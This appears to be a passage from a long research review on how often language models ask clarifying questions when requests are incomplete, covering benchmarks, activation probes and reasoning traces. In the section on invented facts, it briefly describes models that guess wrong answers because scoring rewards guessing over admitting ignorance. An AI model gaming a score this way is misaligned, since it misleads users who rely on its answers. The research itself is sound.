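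Some evidence suggests that language models respond to their own text in this way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted an agent's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence, in the agent's own voice, saying that its second choice was correct. Such sentences affected which move the agent preferred. Controls indicated that the effect came from the sentences' meaning and not just from the extra text, and it was weaker later in the reasoning. A line such as "The user probably means Nico" in a model's hidden reasoning might similarly tip the visible reply towards an answer.

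Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the user's words reveal a lot about what the user wants, and large when the words are ambiguous and the model can't collect more information, for example by asking a clarifying question. They also propose a remedy in which an expert watches the model act and shows at each step what the expert would have done. Recorded conversations can't provide this because they don't show how the expert would have continued if the model had made a different move.

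### What a predictor can inherit

The five-step argument does not depend on the people in the training text asking too rarely. Suppose the text consists of chat transcripts in which professionals answer enquiries, and 80 of 100 respond to an ambiguous request with a question. The best predictor then asks with probability 0.80, and a system that always picks the most likely reply asks every time. The text differs from the toy corpus, but the loss is the same.

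A predictor can also learn which requests call for a question. If pharmacists ask about the patient's age in 95 of 100 enquiries about cough medicine and in 2 of 100 about sticking plasters, the best predictor will reproduce both rates, because it can tell the two kinds of enquiry apart by their wording. It will behave as if it had considered the harm of a wrong dose, although nobody gave it a value for L. It can learn a stopping rule from the pharmacists in the same way. If they ask about age, then about other medicines, and then give their advice, the predictor learns to give advice once the transcript contains both facts.

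Experiments suggest that imitation can teach a model when to stop and ask. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models failed completely on ambiguous queries at first but reached high accuracy after imitation training, which uses the next-token loss.

Learning when to ask from professional transcripts has limits. A pharmacist at a counter who can see that the customer is holding a toddler won't ask how old the patient is, so a model trained on transcripts of such conversations learns not to ask. Chat transcripts are a safer source because the pharmacist has only the customer's words. Professional transcripts may also be a small part of the training text. If they make up 5% of it, professionals ask 80% of the time, other writers ask 10% of the time, and the request doesn't indicate which kind of conversation it belongs to, the best predictor asks with probability 0.135.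 Even a predictor that asks with probability 0.80 still guesses one time in five in cases where a question is always the right response.

Training may also fail to teach a rule that the text does contain. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and one reaches a goal. The model receives a list of all the links and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. The first step is hard because the model has to look ahead to find which path reaches the goal. The later steps are easy during training because the model is shown the correct path so far and only has to look up the next link. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, and Mamba, a rival design, both learned the easy steps but failed at the puzzle. Training the model to predict several tokens at once fixed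 the problem in some settings.

Conversations with clarifying questions have a structure similar to Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle. Once a transcript shows the question and the user's reply, the final answer is easy to predict. But the decision to ask comes earlier, and it depends on what the user might say and how that would change the answer. The puzzle shows that good examples may not be enough to teach a model this decision, though it doesn't show that language models fail at it.

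### Three different claims

People who say that next-token prediction gives a model no stopping rule may mean any of these:

- The training objective contains no explicit rule.
- The trained model doesn't represent a rule internally.
- The model is unable to ask when it should.

The premises support only the claim that the next-token objective gives a model no rule for when to stop and ask. This claim applies to base models and to imitation training, which share the same loss, but developers can choose other objectives. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model both for choosing well between asking and answering and for asking questions that elicit the missing fact.

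A network can still develop internal representations that its loss doesn't specify. Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves alone. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) recounts that the model developed an internal representation of the board, and that its outputs changed when researchers altered this representation. Tracking the board evidently helped it predict moves. Similarly, tracking what a customer hasn't yet said would help a model predict when a pharmacist asks another question.

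*Grounding Without Corrective Control* also warns that training on text works less well for facts that someone would have to observe or measure, such as the size of a user's living room. But the text of the request shows whether the user gave the size, so a model could represent that the size is missing even though it cannot determine the size. Only experiments on trained models can establish whether they represent this.

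In principle, a next-token predictor can ask when it should. Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why using the chain rule of probability, which says that the probability of any sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. For every way of conducting a conversation, including the best possible one, there is therefore a next-token predictor that follows it exactly. This doesn't show that training will find that predictor. Real models have at least some of the necessary skills, since Su and Cardie found that the same model can recognise ambiguity much more readily when the prompt tells it to analyse a question than when the prompt tells it to answer.

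### Are chat models still next-token predictors?

Chat models have been through post-training, and people in online forums disagree about whether "next-token predictor" still describes them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy considers language models fundamentally next-token predictors and finds terms like "understanding" misleading when applied to them.

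Critics of the phrase "next-token prediction" say it fits only the first stage of training, since reinforcement learning teaches the model to write whatever earns a high reward, whether or not a person would have written it. They add that even in the first stage, a model can learn to prepare for something it will write many words later, because the loss on a later token also adjusts the network's computation on earlier ones.

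Defenders of the phrase reply that a chat model still predicts what an assistant would say. In their view, post-training changes whose words the model predicts, and reinforcement learning mostly makes a few useful patterns more likely. The model never influences the text it learns from during pretraining, so they doubt that a comparatively small amount of further training could make it act to bring about results. Their main evidence is that models still invent facts. A made-up detail in a biography makes sense as a prediction of what a knowledgeable assistant would say, but not as an attempt to inform the user.

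Invented facts can't settle the dispute, however, because a system optimized only for a high score might invent them too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. They note that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A guess about Rosberg therefore fits both views equally well.

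Neither view is enough to predict how often a chat model will ask. If the model predicts an assistant's words, that depends on whether the assistant would ask, and if the model pursues a reward, it depends on whether the reward favours questions. *Represented but misread* (2026) proposes that post-training leaves most of a model's internal representations intact and changes how the model turns them into an answer. If so, post-training could make a model ask less often without making it worse at recognising what a request leaves out.

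The two views can also be combined in one formula. In reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty for moving away from the probabilities that the model had before. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best probabilities for the model to end up with are:

P_new(reply) ∝ P_old(reply) × exp(reward / β)

The first factor comes from what the model learned by prediction, and the second comes from the reward. In the toy corpus, the model starts with a 10% chance of asking. That chance rises to 69% if a question earns 3β more reward than either answer, and falls to about 0.6% if it earns 3β less.

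## How often do chat models ask when a request is incomplete?

Training can make a model more or less likely to ask clarifying questions, so the rate has to be measured. In logged conversations, earlier OpenAI models asked for clarification in only about 2% of their turns. Some models tested in 2026 asked more often but still answered most incomplete requests without asking.

### Ordinary conversations

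In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh and colleagues compared three collections of English conversations. WildChat, whose users got free access in exchange for their data, and Microsoft's Bing Chat logs both record people talking to OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant.

GPT-4o mini labelled each turn. A turn counted as a clarification if the speaker was trying to understand what the other speaker meant or clear up a misunderstanding. Other labels covered corrections ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), restatements of an earlier request, and "overresponses", which contain more than the other speaker reasonably asked for. The table adds corrections and restatements together.

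| Share of turns | Assistant is a model | Assistant is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects or restates | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |

The human assistants clarified just as rarely as the models, so the 2% figure alone doesn't show that the models asked too rarely. Better evidence is that users had to correct the model or repeat themselves in nearly a quarter of their turns, about three times as often as people talking to a human assistant. Shaikh and colleagues caution that the tasks in the three collections differ, which may explain some of this gap.

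The overlong replies may partly take the place of questions, since some of them probably cover several readings of a request at once.

Problems also tended to continue once they started. In WildChat, a user's turn signalled a problem 12% of the time at the start of a conversation and 30% of the time right after another such turn. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. This doesn't prove that one misunderstanding causes the next, since a request that is hard for the model could produce both. Some users gave up and started again. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

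These figures are old. The WildChat conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which analyses the same data.

### RIFTS: requests that led to trouble

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, to compare models directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict, from the user's message alone, how the user would continue after the reply, and kept the requests for which its predictions were correct and most confident. The right response was a clarifying question if the user was likely to correct the model or need something cleared up, and a follow-up question if the user was likely to build on the reply. The remaining requests called for neither.

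| Model | Asked when a correction was likely | Asked when the user was likely to need clarification | Held back when no question was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.1% | 8.2% | 90.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.8% | 4.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 2.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.4% | 2.7% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 0.7% | 96.4% |

The seven models tested averaged 23% overall, about the same as a program that always answers without asking a question. Such a program would score 24%, because 139 of the 578 test requests needed no question. Choosing at random among the three responses would score 33%.

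Some of the requests clearly need a question, such as "I need to remove a heart", but others are debatable. Someone who asks "What causes tailbone pain?" may be happy with a list of common causes, and a request for a football prediction mostly requires recent news, which the user may not have either. The predictor was also weak, scoring 0.61 across all the test conversations (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), although keeping only its most confident correct predictions should have helped. It learned from users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a better model might satisfy some of these users without asking. RIFTS probably overstates how many questions were needed, but doubtful labels alone can't easily explain why models asked in only 0–4% of the worst cases.

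### When the user's reply doesn't help

Earlier benchmarks mostly tested models on a single request. For *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,000 requests covering eight kinds of ambiguity and asked models whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-3.5 was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. The smaller models did worse and tended to call nearly everything ambiguous.

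By the end of 2025, researchers were testing whether models could keep making this decision as a conversation went on. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question. They then used language models to write replies from six types of user, which gave 6,120 short dialogues. If the assistant has asked for the details of a three-day trip, for example, the users might reply as follows:

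- **Precise:** Kyoto, 12–14 March, about $800, with temples.
- **Vague:** somewhere in Japan in early spring.
- **Off-focus:** is Japan safe to travel to?
- **Contradictory:** keep it cheap, or actually make it fancy.
- **Factually wrong:** somewhere in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower.
- **Refusal:** just make the plan, anything is fine.

The model should generally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after any of the other four types of reply. The table shows how often ten models made the right choice, with those four types averaged together.

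| Model | Precise | Four unclear types | Refusal | All six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 88.4% | 39.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.1% | 35.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.8% | 73.6% | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 92.8% | 14.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 80.7% | 40.7% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% | 82.8% | 31.5% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 83.6% | 44.4% | 71.2% |
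| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 73.6% | 49.1% | 68.6% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 68.2% | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.6% | 44.5% | 72.9% | 57.9% |

A program that always asked would score about 67%, since four of the six types call for a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came fairly close to always asking. They nearly always asked after an unclear reply, but Claude also asked after 63% of the precise replies, and Gemini after 86% of the refusals. Qwen 2.5 7B usually answered regardless of the user's reply.

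Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon, especially later in the conversation. This was true of the smaller models. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, made the right choice in 87% of first turns but only 21% of third turns. However, three of the ten models, including Claude and Gemini, did better on the third turn than on the second. The results by user type also show many unnecessary questions.

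These models asked far more often than the ones in the WildChat logs, and an obvious reason is their instructions. Luo and colleagues told each model to decide between answering and asking, and to begin its reply with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". The benchmark therefore measures how well a model chooses when told to, and the model may behave quite differently in an ordinary chat.

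### What people ask about

People let many ambiguities pass without asking for clarification. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 recorded dialogues from a building game set in a Minecraft-like world. One player, the architect, can see the target structure and gives instructions to the other, the builder, who places the blocks.

The dialogues contain 182 clarifying questions and 218 questions that ask for confirmation, such as "like that?" Experts had marked 40 places where a phrase could refer to more than one thing. Only one of these was close to the subject of a later clarifying question. Often the ambiguity made no difference. When the architect says "that's perfect", it may be unclear what "that" refers to, but the builder has nothing to fix. People asked about things that would change what they built, such as the colour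 of the blocks or whether a row should run diagonally.

Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same conversations up to the relevant point. In 16 of the 40 places, the unclear phrase referred to something in the game world. Neither the human builders nor Llama 2 13B in its ordinary form asked about any of these. DeepSeek-R1 8B asked a relevant question in three cases and Llama 3.3 70B in five. For example, when the architect wanted a tower on "the red end", Llama 3.3 asked which end that was.

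A clarifying question can be useful even when a person wouldn't ask it. In one dialogue, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The human builder guessed and later had to rebuild much of the structure, while a model asked whether to mirror the blocks.

The researchers report the reverse for uncertainty about the task, with people asking more than the models. The models never placed blocks and then checked with "like that?", and they never interrupted to ask whether a pattern was about to repeat. They did ask sensible questions about colour and direction, but the paper gives no count of task questions for each model. This comparison is therefore less certain than the one about unclear references, which itself rests on a few cases judged by one person. The prompt also told the models that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction was unclear, while the human builders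 could place a block and see whether the architect objected, which in a game is often quicker than asking.

### Models tested in 2026

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about. A question about Geronimo, for example, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026 they gave both versions of each question to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

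The models asked for the missing information, or declined to answer, in 33.7% of the incomplete cases. The rate for each of the five models was between 32% and 36%. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing, so a user would rarely know that the model had guessed.

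The test may have discouraged clarifying questions, since the system prompt told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings. A model also shouldn't have asked every time, because some of the shortened questions still strongly suggested one answer.

Newer models do not always ask more often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested models on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. When the models could see the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, fell in between. There was often good reason to ask, since the vaguest descriptions led to the wrong piece 77% of the time.

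In this task, the user can't be relied on to catch a wrong guess. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to 210 people in five groups, each given different information. Those who could read the model's usual message but not see which piece it had placed accepted 78% of the wrong placements. This weakens the case for answering first and letting the user correct mistakes.

How often a system asks also depends on how people word their requests. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an assistant that health professionals used to search a clinical database. The assistant asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions that people worded themselves, but after under 2% of those that the researchers had fixed in advance or the assistant had suggested.

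Other tests from 2026 also found too few clarifying questions. Su and Cardie found that models rarely ask about ambiguous queries even when they can recognise the ambiguity. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions than ambiguous programming tasks required. In the simulated interviews of *ReqElicitGym* (2026), models had to find out what a client wanted from a piece of software, and all of them asked far more exploratory questions than clarifying ones. A model can therefore ask many questions without checking what the user meant.

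The 2% from the old logs and the 33.7% from 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all assistant turns, many of which needed no question, while the second comes from questions that were all missing something. Neither the 2% nor the near-zero scores on RIFTS should be quoted as the rate for a current model. But models still usually answer an incomplete request without asking, unless something in the prompt encourages them to ask.

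### Health conversations

Asking matters more in health, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and people often don't know which details are important. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real health conversations with chatbots, describes a patient who asked how to reduce a lab value. The patient mentioned only later that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it.

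One of the seven themes in OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark is "context-seeking," which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as noticing that key information is missing and asking for whatever would be most informative. The full benchmark scores replies against 48,562 criteria, and most of its conversations are synthetic.

One evaluation suggests that models are improving. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a panel of physicians reviewing 3,500 replies written by models and by other physicians. GPT-5.5 Instant was less likely to fail to ask for context it needed than the older models or the physicians who wrote replies. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and the announcement doesn't give the rates, so the improvement could be large or small.

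A model that scores well on written cases may do worse in conversation with the public. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, describe an earlier trial in which models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given the full text. When laypeople acted out the same scenarios and consulted the same models, accuracy fell by more than half, to the level of people without a model. Sayres and colleagues attribute this mainly to users' difficulty providing the necessary context. A model that asked for the missing context might have closed some of the gap.

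They therefore built a chatbot, the Wayfinding AI, that asks for context before settling on an answer. They made it from Gemini 2.5 Flash with adjusted prompts and reinforcement learning, and compared it with the ordinary version. In a randomised study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both, without being told which was which. Participants rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. In earlier interviews, people had valued being asked for context even when it delayed the answer by several turns.

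This is good evidence that people will put up with questions about their health, but it does not show that they got more accurate advice. Some of the preference may also have been for the Wayfinding AI's layout, which differed from the other chatbot's. The Wayfinding AI displayed its best answer so far in a separate column beside the questions, so people didn't have to choose between getting an answer and being asked for more.

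### How the tests affect the rates

Sadi and colleagues' rules counted a reply that only asked for the missing information as declining to answer. But the two human scorers marked many such replies as wrong answers, and a few as right ones. Checking whether the scorers agreed didn't reveal the mistake, because both had made it.

A later review relabelled 247 replies, 238 of them to incomplete questions. After the review, 239 of the 710 replies to incomplete questions counted as unanswered: the 238 relabelled replies and one that had run out of space. Before the review, the same data would have shown the models almost never asking, instead of asking a third of the time.

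Automatic labelling also has problems when questions are rare. Shaikh and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against 108 messages they had labelled by hand, but only seven were clarifications, and it scored 0.67 out of 1 on those. A labeller that finds two-thirds of the real clarifications and wrongly marks 1% of other turns would report a rate of 2.3% when the true rate is 2%, but over 40% of the turns it counted would be mistakes. If the true rate were 0.5%, it would report 1.3%.

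Models are also only a rough substitute for people in judging the quality of a question. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate clarifying questions from 0 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 gave very high or very low scores less often than people did, which can make models look more alike than they are. It was also one of the models tested and had written about a quarter of the material. These problems don't affect the table of ten models above, which depends only on whether each model asked or answered.

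Simulated users raise a different problem, because researchers choose the mix of user types. Luo and colleagues weighted their six types equally, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 74.8% and Qwen 2.5 7B a score of 57.9%. If half of all users were precise and the other five types made up 10% each, Qwen would lead by 73% to 60%. The right weights depend on how real users behave, which a benchmark of simulated users can't measure.

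ClarifyMT-Bench also uses dialogues written in advance, including the assistant's first question. A model that would have asked a better question gets no credit for the better reply it might have received. Since the researchers did not list the facts each request needed, they inferred the right choice largely from the type of user. A model that asks how many people are going to Kyoto is marked as over-asking, although the number could easily affect what an $800 budget covers.

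*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) used a simulated user instead of a fixed script. Gemini 3 Flash played the user and replied to whatever questions models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 asked. The researchers ran the test twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a reminder that requests might be ambiguous. Comparing the runs shows what a model does by default and what it does when encouraged to ask.

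But a simulated user that has all the facts and gives them whenever the model asks won't reproduce the trouble that laypeople had in the medical trial. Replying also takes the simulated user no effort, so a model can raise its score by asking about everything unless the researchers penalise questions.

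## Do models notice missing information even when they do not ask?

A model that answers an incomplete request may have missed the gap, or it may have noticed it and answered anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting the model's questions, so they have also looked at how models judge a question when asked about it directly, at the numbers inside the network, and at the reasoning that some models write before they reply.

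### Asking the model for a verdict

Su and Cardie used the same questions to test whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that Sewon Min and colleagues made in 2020 from questions people had typed into Google. Annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For each ambiguous question, AmbigQA supplies rewrites that each have only one reading. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?"

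Ten models answered the questions, and Su and Cardie scored the answers for accuracy. GPT-5 nano then labelled each reply by whether it contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In a separate run, Su and Cardie prompted the same ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous and explain why. The table compares these judgments with how often the models asked for clarification.

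| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
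| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Eight of the ten models called 60–80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, yet none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Seven answered these questions in over 95% of their replies. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest rate, 85.7%, but GPT-5 nano labeled almost none of Qwen's other replies as refusals or questions, so the labels may be rough. The models were also instructed to answer directly, which probably discouraged questions.

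Su and Cardie describe this pattern as "knowing but not showing", but "knowing" is too generous for some of the models. Qwen2.5 14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its answers hardly help to tell the two apart. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake and called nearly every question clear. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. Even so, when GPT-4.1 called one of these 1,000 questions ambiguous, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 57.5% for someone who called all of them ambiguous.

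Some of the false alarms may be real ambiguities that the annotators missed. But GPT-4.1 also labeled as ambiguous 52% of the rewrites, which people had written to have only one reading. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it defined a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of almost any short question.

A model may also correctly call a question ambiguous but identify different missing information than people do. When the models were right that a question was ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to shared names more often than human annotators did, and to unclear scope less often. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" has unclear scope because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

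Su and Cardie then repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 0.3% of ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%. When asked for a verdict, GPT-4o called 62.4% of these questions ambiguous, down from 80.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models took the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. A passage about Nico Rosberg's debut supplies an answer, but it doesn't show which Rosberg the user meant.

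These verdicts came from a separate run, so they show that a model can spot an ambiguity when told to look for one, but not that it had done so while answering. A common alternative is to have a model rephrase the question several times, answer each version, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that this method can miss ambiguities because a model has to interpret a question in order to rephrase it. If every rephrasing says "Nico Rosberg", the answers will agree and the question will look clear.

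### Questions that stop mid-sentence

Missing information should be easiest to notice when a request is visibly unfinished. If someone says "What is the capital of" and stops, a listener will probably ask "Of where?" Addlesee, Lemon and Eshghi (2024), in *Clarifying Completions*, collected 3,000 such clarifying questions from people and tested whether language models could produce suitable ones. Only the larger models could, and only when the prompt included examples from the collection. Such questions matter for people with memory impairments, who may need help to finish a sentence.

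Addlesee and colleagues concluded that models that write one token at a time can, in principle, process language as it arrives. Next-token prediction should help with cut-off questions. After "What is the capital of", a good predictor assigns a high probability to place names and a low one to the end of the message. "When was Rosberg's first Grand Prix?" gives no such signal, because the sentence is complete even though it doesn't specify which Rosberg. A model could therefore handle cut-off questions well and still miss most underspecified requests.

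Later work on this problem has mostly concerned spoken conversation, where software has to decide whether the user has finished talking. *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system that can listen and talk at the same time. Its prompt tells Llama 3 8B to judge whether the user's question is complete. The model produces a "speak" token if the question is complete and it has enough information, and a "listen" token otherwise. *DuplexMamba* (2025) instead used example replies for incomplete input, such as "It seems like your question got cut off."

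In both systems, a next-token predictor can learn to write that a request is unfinished. *DuplexAct* (2026), a benchmark for spoken models, includes finer judgements. A model may start answering slightly early if the user's remaining words won't change the response, but it should ask a question if an interruption is ambiguous.

### Reading the gap from a model's activations

While a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something about the prompt from these numbers. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used probes to test whether models register that a question is unanswerable. On one set of maths problems, the method worked as follows:

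1. They took pairs of problems that differed by a small edit, which made one of each pair unanswerable.
2. They ran each problem through the model without letting it write anything, and saved one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Call this list of numbers h.
3. They used some of the problems to find a list of weights w and a constant b that made the formula P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) come out high for unanswerable problems and low for the rest.
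4. They applied the finished formula to problems that they had held back. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable problem gets a higher value than an answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
5. They repeated the process with shuffled labels, and again with a classifier that saw only which words each problem contained.

Across six open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the probes averaged 0.94–0.98 on the kind of question they had trained on. A flexible enough method can find patterns in noise, but shuffled labels gave only 0.47–0.52. Unanswerable questions may also use different words, but on the paired maths problems, a classifier that saw only the words did no better than chance. The models' activations therefore contained information about the missing information before the models began to write.

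The probes also worked on a second set of maths problems, scoring 0.77–0.97. They were less convincing on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. The datasets for this test take their answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, so the word-based classifier scored 0.94 on them.

A successful probe shows that someone can decode information from a model's activations, but it does not prove that the model uses that information. Activations contain a great deal about a prompt, and researchers fit the probe to labels that the model never receives. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which describes a probe that decodes the remaining length of a reply, makes the same distinction.

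Researchers can test whether the information affects behaviour by changing the activations. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) did this with three older models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*. Their probes classified AmbigQA questions correctly 91–95% of the time, and much of the signal came from one to three neurons (positions in the list of activations). They then altered those neurons on 500 ambiguous questions that each model normally answered. Changing three neurons made Llama withhold an answer or ask for clarification in 52% of cases. Changing one neuron had this effect in 18% of cases for Mistral and 13% for Gemma.

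These neurons clearly influence whether a model answers, but they may not represent ambiguity. The clear questions were more detailed rewrites of the ambiguous ones, so a probe could tell them apart by length or detail. The signal also appeared in the network's first few layers, where such simple features would be expected. Zhang and colleagues calculated the change from questions that the models had declined to answer, so it may have made the models decline questions in general. The paired maths problems are better evidence that models notice missing information, though Kamiński and colleagues didn't test whether the signal they found affects what a model does.

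The researchers tested whether a probe could make up for a model's failure to ask. In simulated conversations with four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, the software made the model ask a question whenever the probe indicated that a fact was missing. This raised the share of tasks completed correctly for two models, lowered it for one and made no clear difference for the fourth. Replacing the probe with a perfect detector would have raised that share by at most another 8 percentage points, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem for these models.

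### What reasoning models write before they answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, so researchers can check whether they mention missing information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 school maths problems. For example, calculating how many metres James runs in a week requires the length of each sprint, the number of sprints per session and the number of sessions. If any of these is missing, the problem has no definite answer.

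Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements on a wider range of questions, including medical ones, in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. Both studies counted how often a model abstained, that is, declined to give a definite answer and instead asked for the missing fact or said that the question couldn't be answered.

| Model | Study | Noticed the gap in its reasoning | Abstained in its reply |
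|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 32B | Fan and colleagues | 100% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fan and colleagues | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 32B | Fan and colleagues | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | Gu and colleagues | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | Gu and colleagues | 45.3% | 18.6% |

The rates of noticing differ partly because the questions differ, and partly because Fan and colleagues counted any doubt about whether the problem was solvable as noticing. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt around the second step of its reasoning, on average. A model that doubted every problem would score 100% on this measure, so the figures need a comparison with complete problems. For that comparison, Fan and colleagues counted words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might". DeepSeek-R1 used about 45 such words per incomplete problem and 4 per complete one. Its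 responses to incomplete problems were only 2.6 times as long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, interrupted five reasoning models partway through unanswerable maths problems and asked them to explain why the problem couldn't be solved. One problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it. The models could often give a correct explanation, even when they went on to invent an answer or ran out of space. But the request had already told them that the problem was unanswerable. Liu and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations during reasoning to detect whether a problem was answerable, and most were over 80% accurate by the end. By then, however, a model may have already written that something is missing, and the probe may be picking up those words.

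A model that notices a gap and makes an assumption instead of asking could still tell the user. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested whether AI agents do this on data-science tasks. Some agents recognised in their working notes that the task was ambiguous, although almost none did when the unclear part was the objective. Their final answers rarely presented the assumption as something the user could change, and no model did so in more than 4% of cases.

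### Does reasoning training make models worse at abstaining?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason for longer catch fewer gaps and abstain less often. The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

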